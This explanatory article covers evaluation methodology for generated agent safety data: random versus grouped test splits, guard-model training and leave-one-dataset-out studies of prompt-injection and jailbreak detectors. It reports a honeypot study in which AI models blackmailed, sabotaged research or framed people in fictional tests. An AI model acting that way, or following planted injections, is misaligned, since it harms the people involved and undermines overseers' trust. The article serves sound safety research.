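# Held-out test splits in generated agent safety data: by risk category, generator model, prompt template and tool environment

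## How agent safety scenarios are generated and split

A held-out test split is the part of a dataset that developers keep out of training so that they can measure the finished model on cases it has not seen. The measurement is less reliable when the test cases resemble the training cases, which is hard to avoid in AI agent safety. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Developers use thousands of invented situations to train agents to act safely and to train other models to monitor them. Language models now write most of these situations from a list of risks, a set of prompts and a library of tools. A test set from the same source shares its model, risks, prompts and tools with the training set, even if no case appears in both.

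### Agents and guard models

A chatbot answers, while an agent also does things: it reads files, sends email, moves money. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAgent*, describe this as a loop. A user gives the agent an instruction $u$. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$, usually a call to one of its tools, and the environment returns an observation $\omega_t$, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The loop runs until the agent finishes the task or reaches a step limit. In symbols,

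$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid u, \tau_{t-1}), \qquad \tau_{t-1} = (a_1, \omega_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, \omega_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with its trainable parameters $\theta$, and $\tau_{t-1}$ is everything that has happened so far. The full record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs is the trajectory.

A scenario is one generated training or test case, made up of a user request, the available tools, any planted risk, and a criterion for safe behavior. The scenario pool is all the scenarios that one pipeline produces, before they are split into training and test sets.

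Developers use such pools to train both agents and guard models, which read what an agent has done and judge whether it is safe. To train an agent, Zhou and colleagues pair each risky situation with a safe next action, then fine-tune the agent's model to make that action more probable. Among the guard models, *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts a trajectory as unsafe if any step is unsafe, even if the final answer looks harmless. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to judge a partial trajectory, so that it can block an action before it runs. Training a guard does not change the agent it monitors, as *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes about its own guard.

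When an agent is tested, it chooses its own actions, and the pipeline supplies only the request, the tools and the tool outputs. A guard tested on generated data typically sees a trajectory written entirely by the pipeline, including the agent's mistakes. This matters for splitting because the guard can pick up patterns typical of the generator model from many more parts of the trajectory.

The two uses can also overlap, as in *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses one data engine for both. The engine produced 32,787 pairs of trajectories for training agents, and the paper's guard model checked the safe versions and kept 28,705. In later reinforcement learning, the guard also supplied the safety part of the agent's reward, which is the whole reward when the user's request is itself malicious. On AgentHarm, a benchmark from outside the pipeline that measures compliance with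 harmful requests, the harm score was 20.32% with filtered data, compared with 31.91% with unfiltered data. But an agent trained this way learns the guard's standard of safety, which the guard learned from the same engine, so a test set from that engine would be poorly suited to finding errors the two share.

### One scenario, step by step

In an invented, harmless example, the secretary of an amateur choir uses an agent to manage the choir's calendar and email. A typical pipeline would build a scenario about this in six steps, and each step gives the scenarios that pass through it something in common.

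**Sampling a risk.** The pipeline draws from a risk taxonomy, a tree of risk categories and subcategories. Some taxonomies have three parts, for where the risk enters, how the agent fails and what harm follows, and the pipeline draws one entry from each. Suppose it draws "acting without confirmation", where the agent does something hard to undo without asking first. The name alone gives a model little to write from, so the prompt usually explains it. Xiong and colleagues publish a prompt with slots for the risk category's scope, common targets and typical unsafe workflows. Scenarios in the same subcategory therefore start from much the same description of what goes wrong.

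**Sampling tools.** Next the pipeline draws a tool suite, a set of tools from one simulated environment, which in this example is calendar and email. A "tool" is often just a name, a list of arguments and a sentence about what it does, and another model simulates its output. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of 2,084 tools drawn from public programming interfaces and the older collections ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, with simulated tools to fill the gaps. The roughly 10,000 tools behind *AgentDoG* come mainly from the same two collections. Xiong and colleagues have a model write tool descriptions for each scenario instead of using a fixed library.

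Scenarios that use the same tool suite share tool names, argument formats and output formats. They also share a range of possible accidents, since an agent can't wire money with a calendar tool. Because ToolBench and ToolAlpaca are public, scenario pools made by separate teams can also overlap in these ways.

A planner, a language model with a planning prompt, turns the risk and the tools into a scenario skeleton. In the choir's case, the secretary might ask the agent to cancel the rehearsals that fall in the school holidays. The calendar search returns four entries, one of which belongs to a children's group that uses the same calendar. The risk arises at the delete call, where the agent could delete that group's entry too.

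The pipeline can generate two scenarios from this one plan, a safe one in which the agent asks about the fourth entry and an unsafe one in which it deletes all four and emails everybody. Li and colleagues build such pairs, and their planner sets the intended outcome before any dialogue is generated. The two scenarios are near-duplicates with opposite labels, since they share the request, the tools, the calendar and quite possibly much of the wording.

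Not every pipeline plans like this:

- Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, start with a safe trajectory, choose one to three points in it, and alter the action, tool call, state or report there to introduce a risk.
- Zhou and colleagues fix no outcome. They let an agent run in a simulated environment until an evaluator model flags an action as unsafe, and the history up to that point becomes the risk scenario.
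- Jiang and colleagues sample tools and an environment and have one model write the complete trajectory.

Closely related examples also occur without paired versions. Zhou and colleagues generate several instructions for each combination of tools and risk, then several trajectories for each instruction.

The generator is the language model that writes the scenario or trajectory, including the dialogue and the tool outputs. It often works from a template, which is a text pattern with slots. A simple template might be "You are [role] at [organization]. Ask the assistant to [task] before [deadline]." Changing the slot values can replace a choir secretary with a dentist's receptionist while leaving the sentence rhythm and the urgent deadline the same. The template from Xiong and colleagues is much longer and combines fixed instructions with slots for a user profile, an everyday domain in which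 to disguise the risk, and a minimum number of tools.

A pipeline may divide the writing of a scenario among several components. Li and colleagues have separate components for the user's query, the tool descriptions, the tool calls, the tool outputs and the agent's replies, but they name a single generation model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write training instructions, to simulate the environment and as an evaluator. Scenarios from one generator are likely to share phrasing, stock names, typical length and the style of their error messages. Scenarios from one template also share wording and order.

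**Filtering.** Fixed rules check that the tool calls are well formed, and a judge model checks that the story makes sense and fits its intended label. For example, the judge might reject a choir scenario in which the calendar never showed whose rehearsal the agent deleted. *AgentDoG* kept only about 52% of trajectories after filtering. Xiong and colleagues regenerate a rejected trajectory until it passes or the pipeline reaches its retry limit. Jiang and colleagues also remove near-duplicates.

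The scenarios that remain after filtering are those that one judge found clear. This is reasonable quality control, but it reduces the number of borderline cases before anyone splits the data. A model that would fail on such cases therefore loses little of its score on either half of the split.

The choir scenario is then labeled safe or unsafe, usually along with its subcategory. The verdict may come straight from the plan or from a model that reads the result. In *JANUS*, GPT-5.5 wrote all the annotations for the 75,180 training examples. People sometimes check these labels. Li and colleagues had five reviewers from their own team inspect all 1,000 trajectories in their benchmark. The reviewers changed only 5 safe/unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to the finer risk labels, across 129 trajectories. This suggests that the automatic verdicts were much more reliable than the finer labels,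 though the reviewers were not independent of the project.

Agreement was weaker in *SafeAgent*, where the evaluator's safety judgments matched human ones with a Cohen's kappa of 0.512, compared with 0.625 between humans (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A labeler's errors run through the whole pool, so they appear in both the training and test data. If it wrongly labels every polite refusal as safe, a model can learn that mistake in training and be scored as correct for repeating it in the test.

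Choosing the label before the text is written causes another problem. A generator instructed to write a failure may also change unrelated features of the text, for instance by giving the agent's messages a more hurried tone. The tone then predicts the label throughout the pool. A feature that predicts the label because of how the data were made, rather than because of the risk itself, is called a shortcut. A guard that relies on this one would score well on the pool but miss a calm agent that deletes the wrong rehearsal.

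### Random splits and group hold-outs

In a random split, developers assign individual scenarios to training or test by chance, regardless of their origin. The safe version of the choir scenario may therefore end up in the training set and the unsafe version in the test set.

Running the pipeline a second time to get fresh test cases keeps exact copies out but changes little else. Li and colleagues generated 2,000 additional trajectories for training a guard, with independently sampled scenarios, tools and risks and no overlap with their benchmark. They still rightly describe the benchmark as "in-distribution" for that guard, because the new trajectories came from the same engine and covered the same taxonomy.

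In a group hold-out, developers choose a property, keep every scenario with a particular value of that property out of training, and test on those scenarios. The pipeline above offers four properties to choose from, and each hold-out is a way to answer a different question:

- Risk subcategory: does the model handle a kind of risk that it never met in training?
- Generator: does the model do as well when a different language model has written the scenarios?
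- Template: does the model still recognize the risk when the familiar wording and structure are gone?
- Tool environment: does the model act or judge correctly with tools and surroundings that are new to it?

Developers of agent safety data already use some of these held-out splits. *AgentDoG*, for example, built its test set with a separate tool library, and Zhou and colleagues ran one test on risk types excluded from training.

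A group hold-out guarantees that test scenarios are new only in the property that defines the groups. A test set with unfamiliar tools can still come from the same generator, templates and judge as the training set. Developers can also use a combined hold-out, in which the test scenarios are new in two or more properties, but they then have to discard, or purge, scenarios that would overlap with both the training and test sets. They can also rotate the hold-out, training a fresh model with each group left out in turn, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of group.

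An external test set is further removed from the training data than a group hold-out, because it comes from a different source. Li and colleagues use R-Judge this way, a benchmark they describe as built from records of real agent interactions. External tests come closer to measuring what a buyer of a guard model would want to know. But the risks, writing, tools and labeling rules may all change together, so a lower score does not show which change caused it. A group hold-out is narrower and easier to interpret.

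To compare these splits, suppose a pool holds 4,000 scenarios, with 5 for every combination of 20 risk subcategories, 4 generators and 10 tool suites. The choir scenario is one of the 5 that a particular generator wrote about acting without confirmation in the calendar and email suite. The combinations leave out templates because one template can serve many subcategories and suites.

Real pools are rarely this balanced. *AgentDoG* deliberately keeps a tail of rare risk combinations, and *AgentDoG 1.5* removes some examples from common categories while keeping rare categories whose labels the trajectory clearly supports. Some pools come from only one generator model, so developers can't hold out a generator unless they produce more data with another model.

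## What a random split measures

A random split correctly measures how well a model does on new scenarios from the groups it trained on. Readers misinterpret the score when they take it to show how well the model handles risks, tools or writing that were not in its training data. A random split and a group hold-out have different estimands (the quantities they are meant to estimate), so a gap between their scores doesn't mean that one of them is wrong.

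### Seen groups and new groups

Take a trained model and a pool whose scenarios fall into groups, such as risk subcategories. The model's score on scenario $i$ of group $g$ is

$$s_{gi} = \mu + a_g + \varepsilon_{gi}.$$

The score might be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_g$ is the group effect (the model's average score on group $g$ minus $\mu$), and $\varepsilon_{gi}$ is item noise, which averages zero within a group.

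The group effect has two parts. Some groups are simply harder than others, and a model usually does better on a group if it has trained on other scenarios from it:

$$a_g = d_g + \lambda_g \cdot \mathbf{1}[g \in S].$$

$S$ is the set of groups in the training data, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[g \in S]$ equals 1 for those groups and 0 for others. The difficulty term $d_g$ averages zero over all possible groups, and $\lambda_g$ is the familiarity gain. Therefore, $\mu$ is the model's expected score on a group it has not trained on.

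In a random split of a reasonably large pool, every group is in $S$. With $K$ groups of equal size, the average test score, apart from item noise, is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{random}} = \mu + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g} d_g + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g} \lambda_g .$$

If developers instead hold out each group in turn and average the results, the familiarity term disappears:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{hold-out}} = \mu + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{g} d_g .$$

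The difference between the two is the average familiarity gain. (This treats the $K$ models from the rotation as interchangeable, which is only roughly true, since each has missed a different group.)

A bigger test set from the same pool doesn't close the gap, because it only reduces the noise from sampling individual scenarios. A hundred thousand test scenarios from the same twenty subcategories give a precise estimate of performance on those twenty. The width of a hold-out's confidence interval depends largely on the number of groups.

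A random 20% test split of the 4,000 scenarios described earlier contains 800 scenarios. Each has four siblings with the same subcategory, generator and tool suite, and for about 799 of the 800, at least one sibling ends up in training. Suppose a guard model judges 94% of these test scenarios correctly, but 82% when its developers hold out each subcategory in turn. The guard will be correct about 94% of the time on more scenarios like those it trained on, and about 82% of the time on a new subcategory from the same pipeline. The 82% still includes any gain from generators and tool suites it saw in training.

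A familiarity gain can reflect learning that the developers wanted. A guard that has seen many agents act without confirmation may have learned to recognize that failure in a calendar. It may also have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the hurried tone. Both raise $\lambda_g$, so the gap alone can't distinguish them.

### When the familiar groups are the right test

Suppose a company sells a scheduling assistant with a fixed set of calendar and email tools, and its guard model enforces a written list of twelve prohibited actions. The tools and the twelve risks will be the same every day. A random split is the better test for this company, because holding out one of the risks would measure performance in a situation the company doesn't expect.

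The choice of split can greatly change the measured performance of a classifier. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied safety routers, which choose which of several language models should answer a request. Their main data were 393 requests in seven categories from the public benchmark HELM Safety, with the recorded responses of 44 models. A simple classifier used the words of a request to predict, for each model, whether the response would be harmful. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With the same classifier and features, the AUC was 0.8561 on a random split and 0.6509 with whole categories held out.

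With categories held out, the router also caused more harm on average than the best single model. On the random split it caused less, even though Bhatti and Vaddina picked the single model in hindsight from the test results. They explain that the classifier can learn a request's category when the test attacks come from familiar categories. They call this "legitimate information rather than leakage" if the mix of requests in deployment really is stable.

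That condition is hard for a safety tool to meet, since attackers look for whatever the developers left out. In a generated pool, it may also hold for some properties and fail for others. The risks and tools in deployment may well match those in the pool, but users' messages won't all come from one model and one template.

Using the same source model in training and test data makes more sense when that model is the agent being monitored. The corpus behind *OpenClawBench* (2026) contains 30,398 accepted trajectories from agents running on six language models. It is split 9:1, stratified by source model and task, so both parts have about the same mix. This suits a detector that will monitor the same six models on similar tasks, but it doesn't measure how well the detector would work on a seventh model.

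The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) similarly argues that random splits can give optimistic results in evaluation generally, but that the right split depends on the purpose of the test. A random split is also useful as a first check. A model that fails it hasn't learned the familiar cases, so there is little point in testing it on new ones.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

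The most detailed comparison of the two estimands comes from a related problem, detecting malicious prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules), attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections (instructions planted in emails or tool outputs that an agent reads). The benign prompts include ordinary company emails and everyday questions.

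Fomin passed each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the last layer's activations (the numbers the network computes) at the end of the user's message. Fomin then trained a logistic regression classifier, called a linear probe, to separate malicious from benign prompts using these activations alone.

For the standard evaluation, five-fold cross-validation, Fomin divided the prompts at random into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. In each round of leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin tested on one complete dataset after training on all the others. Two of the datasets use the same password game, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds.

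The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out. This means that the probe misordered about 4 in every 1,000 pairs of a malicious and a benign prompt in cross-validation, and about 88 when the prompts came from unseen datasets. A smaller training set can't explain the drop. The largest dataset has 15,000 prompts, so every leave-one-dataset-out probe trained on at least 85% of the pool, compared with 80% in cross-validation.

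The gap was 8.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 8.0 on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. For the last three models, Fomin chose the layer by leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, which if anything understates their gaps.

Six datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy dataset by dataset on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy with dataset left out | Gap in points |
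|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences mean little. The large differences are hard to explain this way. Enron consists of ordinary company emails, and a probe not trained on them flagged more than one in six as malicious. The range of the differences is just as important, because it means a random-split score can't be corrected by subtracting a standard amount.

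Part of the drop in the pooled AUC may come from differences in scale between the probes' scores. The leave-one-dataset-out scores come from 17 separately trained probes, and the best threshold for calling a prompt malicious varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. Pooling these scores can lower the AUC even if each probe ranks the prompts in its held-out dataset well. Bhatti and Vaddina avoid this by calculating the AUC within each fold and then averaging. Fomin couldn't do that for datasets with only one class, where the AUC is undefined. A deployed detector usually has to use one threshold, so the loss would affect its users whatever the cause.

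### Shortcuts and attempted corrections

A probe can exploit familiar datasets only if it can tell them apart, which turned out to be easy. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at once and many easier to interpret. With the raw last-layer activations instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

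To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin defined a retention score. Let $w_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its coefficient when dataset $i$ is left out. Then

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature whose coefficient falls from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.05. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, 6 separated malicious from benign prompts well in the full pool, so checking only how often each feature fires on the two classes would have missed them.

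A useful feature can also have low retention. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction prompts in the pool, so a feature that correctly detects attempts to extract a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap and be marked as a shortcut. The same ambiguity affects $\lambda_g$, and Mosscap accounts for more shortcuts than any other dataset.

Fomin then tried seven standard corrections, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B. None came close to closing the gap:

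| Correction | Change in leave-one-dataset-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalizes the model for encoding the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing attack categories | −0.8 |
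| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Setting the identified shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The most informative failure was removing the dataset directions, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of email injections, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the attacks arrive in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too, so a method that deletes it also loses information about attacks.

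The gap is well measured, but its cause is still unknown. Fomin warns against attributing it to shortcuts. Removing all 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed the mean AUC on datasets with both classes from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features took over their role.

### How far this applies to agent safety pools

Fomin's probes classify prompts rather than long agent trajectories, and the study didn't involve training an agent. The closest data to an agent setting come from InjecAgent, where the results depended heavily on the underlying model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

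A more serious objection is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class, six all malicious and five all benign. For those, recognizing the dataset is enough to determine the label. Agent safety pipelines often write safe and unsafe versions of the same plan, as *ATBench* does, so recognizing the subcategory or the tool suite helps much less in predicting the label. The datasets also differ from each other in more ways than the subcategories of one pipeline do. Both points suggest that holding out a single property of an agent safety pool would produce a smaller gap.

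Fomin replies that the gap remains on datasets with both classes. Across five of them, the gap ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points, with a weighted average of 12.5. The average excludes a sixth, BIPIA, because 95.3% of its prompts are malicious. Including it would raise the average to 41.1 points, so leaving it out was the cautious choice.

The reply answers most of the objection, since it shows that a large gap can appear even when the test set isn't one-sided. It doesn't show what would happen if every training dataset were balanced too. A probe tested on Jayavibhav, for instance, would normally still have trained on purely malicious and purely benign collections. An agent safety pool with carefully paired scenarios would test that better.

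Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out evaluation understates how much performance drops in deployment when the datasets share a methodology. Scenarios from a single pipeline share nearly all of their methodology, so even a low score on a held-out subcategory may overstate performance with real users.

### Agents trained on cases that resemble the test

An agent could show the same pattern, learning to act well in situations that resemble its training scenarios without changing its behavior elsewhere.

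*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. The test used honeypots, fictional situations in which an agent with a strong goal can reach it by unethical means. In the three sets, the agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did one of these things 22% of the time on average.

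The researchers first tried having Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) that a judge model had filtered to exclude misbehavior. Every transcript showed an agent declining a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%.

Better responses helped much more. Kutasov and colleagues generated the transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted these instructions before training. The agents in the resulting transcripts gave fuller ethical reasons for what they did. Training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

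Training on honeypot-like scenarios nearly solved the problem as measured by the honeypots, but it did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of failures. In the notation above, with a higher score meaning better behavior, the training raised $\lambda_g$ for honeypots and left $\mu$ roughly unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

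Quite different data gave a better result. In these "difficult advice" conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI has no tools and no temptation of its own. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the best honeypot result with about 1/28 as much data. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

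The quality of the responses also mattered a great deal, so this result doesn't mean that training data works better simply because it is further from the test. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Without that step, the honeypot rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

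The experiment also doesn't compare a random split with a group hold-out. The honeypot test predates the training scenarios and wasn't sampled from them, and the audits differ from the honeypots in many ways at once. The experiment shows that a model can do well on cases close to its training without doing well on distant ones, but it can't separate the effects of risk type, wording and tools. Among released models, Kutasov and colleagues observe that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the synthetic honeypots, has a blackmail rate near zero. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the honeypots. This fits the pattern, but the two models differ in many other ways.

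### Two splits of one agent safety pool

A direct test would be to train the same agent twice on one pool of safety data, once with a random split and once with a grouped split, and report both scores. No study published since mid-2025 appears to have done this.

Some projects use grouped splits. The benchmark in *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) puts all variants of a source scenario in the same part of the data. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) does the same with trajectories that share a scenario and a user request, across six benchmarks. This is good practice, but a grouped score alone can't show how much the grouping changed the score.

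Bhatti and Vaddina compared a random split with one that held out whole tool suites, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet prompt injections while using simulated tools. Without training any agents, they picked the safest of two, three or five existing ones on one part of the data. They then measured how much more often that agent caused harm on the rest of the data than the agent that turned out to be safest there. The difference was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points with the random split and 2.7 to 2.8 with tool suites held out. An agent that looks safest with familiar tools may therefore not be the safest with new ones, although three tool suites are little evidence for a general rule.

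One generated pool has guard-model results from both kinds of split. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to write 12,536 trajectories, in some of which the agent obeys a prompt injection. Its main split is random within each domain and type of trajectory. The paper says this split measures generalization "across trajectories, not across tasks or worlds", where a world is an invented user with an employer and contacts. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) then used a second split of the same pool, in which training and test share no task template.

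A simple detector scored higher with tasks held out, which looks like the harder test, than on the random split. The detector is a logistic regression on six features, such as the number of steps, messages to outside addresses and suspicious keywords. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.678 with tasks held out and 0.647 on the random split.

The six features contain almost nothing about the wording of a task, so the detector had little to memorize and little advantage on familiar tasks. The test set with new tasks also has a slightly larger share of full hijacks, in which every step after the injection serves the attacker. The detector catches about nine in ten of these, and this difference accounts for roughly half of the rise in recall from 0.554 to 0.579. The gain from familiarity depends on the model as well as the pool, and a crude model may have none.

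The same pool contains a much stronger shortcut, which holding out tasks doesn't remove. Because of an accident in how the generation jobs ran, most of the invented users in four of the five domains appear in only one type of trajectory. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a lookup table that finds each test trajectory's user in the training data and predicts that user's most common type. It reached 86.1% accuracy on the random split, where always giving the more common answer scores 55.8%, and 86.9% on the split with new tasks.

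DriftNet, a small neural network that reads the full text of each step, has an F1 score of 0.983 with tasks held out. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that names in the text could account for part of this score. They argue that names can't explain how well it finds the exact step where an injection enters, but a network that recognized the user could often predict that step too, because the type of trajectory nearly determines it. The injection comes at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks and at step 2 in almost all other cases.

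The email domain is more reassuring. The jobs there shared one set of users. The lookup table does worse than always giving the more common answer, but DriftNet still scores 0.990. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet only on the split with new tasks, so there is no random-split score to compare with, and they leave testing on unseen users to future work.

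## Holding out risk subcategories

To hold out a risk subcategory, developers remove all of its scenarios from the training data and test the model on them. They then repeat this with a fresh model for each of the other subcategories in the risk taxonomy.

Agent safety projects often don't hold out risk subcategories, even when their data would allow it. In *TRACE*, for example, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model using ASSEBench, a benchmark of 2,293 agent records covering 15 risk types. They split the records randomly 70:15:15 into training, validation and test data, so each risk type could appear in all three.

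### What to remove and what to compare

A low score on a held-out branch may only mean that the branch is hard. To check this, developers can set aside part of the branch as a test set and train two models, one on all the remaining data and one on the same data without the branch. Both models are tested on the same scenarios, so difficulty cancels out, and the difference between their scores estimates the familiarity gain $\lambda_g$ for that branch. The model trained without the branch should get an equal number of replacement scenarios from other branches, so that a smaller training set doesn't account for part of the difference.

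*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses nearly this design for a classifier of user prompts. The classifier trains once on all of WildGuardMix, a public dataset with 14 risk categories, and once without four randomly chosen categories. Accuracy dropped notably on only one of the four, copyright violations, to 62.2%.

Developers also have to decide which safe scenarios to hold out. Li and colleagues give risk labels only to unsafe trajectories, although their pipeline writes safe and unsafe versions of the same plan. If developers select scenarios by these labels, they will hold out the choir scenario in which the agent deletes all four rehearsals but keep the one in which it asks about the fourth in the training set. The guard then trains on the same calendar and request that appear in its test, with the label "safe". A test set with only unsafe scenarios also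 can't measure false alarms, since a guard that flags everything would score 100%. It is better to select by the risk category that the pipeline drew before planning, which applies to both versions, and to hold out both.

### Leaves and branches

Suppose the 20 subcategories in the pool of 4,000 scenarios form five branches of four. If developers hold out one subcategory, 3,800 scenarios remain for training, including 600 from its three siblings. If they hold out the whole branch, 3,200 remain, none of them from siblings. The first split tests whether the model can handle a new variety of a familiar risk, while the second tests whether it can handle an unfamiliar branch of risks. Authors could call either one a test on "unseen risks", so they need to say whether they held out a subcategory or a branch.

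An appendix to the leave-one-dataset-out study shows how much the level at which data is held out can matter. Fomin repeated the evaluation, leaving out whole categories of malicious prompts instead of single datasets. The harmful-request category consists of two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. A probe tested on AdvBench had therefore trained on HarmBench in the original evaluation, but on neither dataset in the new one.

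| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the category left out | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% | −26.5 |
| Jailbreaks (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% | −1.0 |
| Indirect prompt injection (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% | −0.7 |
| Benign prompts (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% | −3.7 |

The baseline is already a hold-out, so the last column shows only the extra loss from removing the siblings. Across all datasets, accuracy fell by 2.6 points and pooled AUC by 2.8. Results varied widely across the four categories, for different reasons.

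**Harmful requests.** Fomin attributes the large drop to the similarity of AdvBench and HarmBench, which form a tight cluster in the model's activations, so training a probe on one helps it with the other. A probe trained on neither caught fewer than half of the harmful requests. It had still trained on WildJailbreak, whose prompts can put a harmful request inside role-play, but this was evidently a poor substitute for training on plainly stated requests.

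The one-point drop for jailbreaks probably doesn't reflect excellent generalization, because the probe seems to have trained on plenty of jailbreaks even when that category was held out. Two other datasets, Jayavibhav and Qualifire, also contain jailbreaks, but Fomin lists them in a separate group of mixed datasets, which isn't among the categories left out.

The average for indirect injection fell by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on its datasets changed in opposite directions. Accuracy on LLMail, the collection of email injections, rose by 9.9 points when training also excluded the other two datasets, BIPIA and InjecAgent. Accuracy on those two must therefore have fallen by about 6 or 7 points on average, depending on how the category average weights them. Fomin suggests that BIPIA and InjecAgent had been adding a confounding signal. That fits the earlier finding that deleting dataset-specific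 directions helped LLMail and hurt InjecAgent, but it remains a guess. Whatever the cause, related training data can make a model worse on a category. Differences of a point deserve little weight here, because the main results give 66.7% for the same category with one dataset left out, not 62.3%.

False alarms rose from 5.8% to 9.5% of prompts when all five benign collections were removed, which left only harmless examples from datasets that also contain attacks. Developers of guard models could run the same check by holding out a whole type of ordinary, harmless task.

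A category's name is also a poor guide to how difficult its contents are. With one dataset left out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, although both belong to the category "harmful requests". Fomin takes this as a reason to hold out datasets instead of categories. In a pool generated by a single pipeline, it is more a reason to publish each subcategory's score next to the average.

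### A taxonomy with three axes

*AgentDoG* and Li and colleagues share a taxonomy with three axes, rather than the single tree discussed so far, and give each unsafe trajectory one label per axis.

| Axis | Family | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source (8) | User input | Malicious instruction or jailbreak; direct prompt injection |
| | Environment | Indirect prompt injection; unreliable information |
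| | Tools | Injected tool description; malicious tool; corrupted tool output |
| | The agent itself | Internal failure, such as flawed reasoning |
| Failure mode (14) | Behavior | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action; flawed planning; wrong tool parameters; choosing a malicious tool; using a tool in the wrong context; not checking tool output; insecure execution; departing from procedure or failing to act; wasteful execution |
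| | Output | Harmful or offensive content; instructions for illegal activity; malicious code; unauthorized disclosure; inaccurate or misleading information |
| Harm (10) | (no families) | Privacy; financial; security; physical; psychological; reputational; societal; public services; fairness; lost function or opportunity |

Distance in this tree is only a rough guide to similarity. Indirect prompt injection has one sibling, unreliable information, but it is arguably most similar to direct prompt injection and to corrupted tool output, which can also carry hidden instructions. Both are in other families, so developers who hold out the whole environment family would still have them in the training data.

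The families also differ greatly in size. Internal failure is the only category in its family, so holding out either one is the same test. Behavior contains 9 of the 14 failure modes. A guard trained without it would have examples only of failures in what the agent writes, so testing it on Behavior would be rather like using an older chatbot filter to judge actions.

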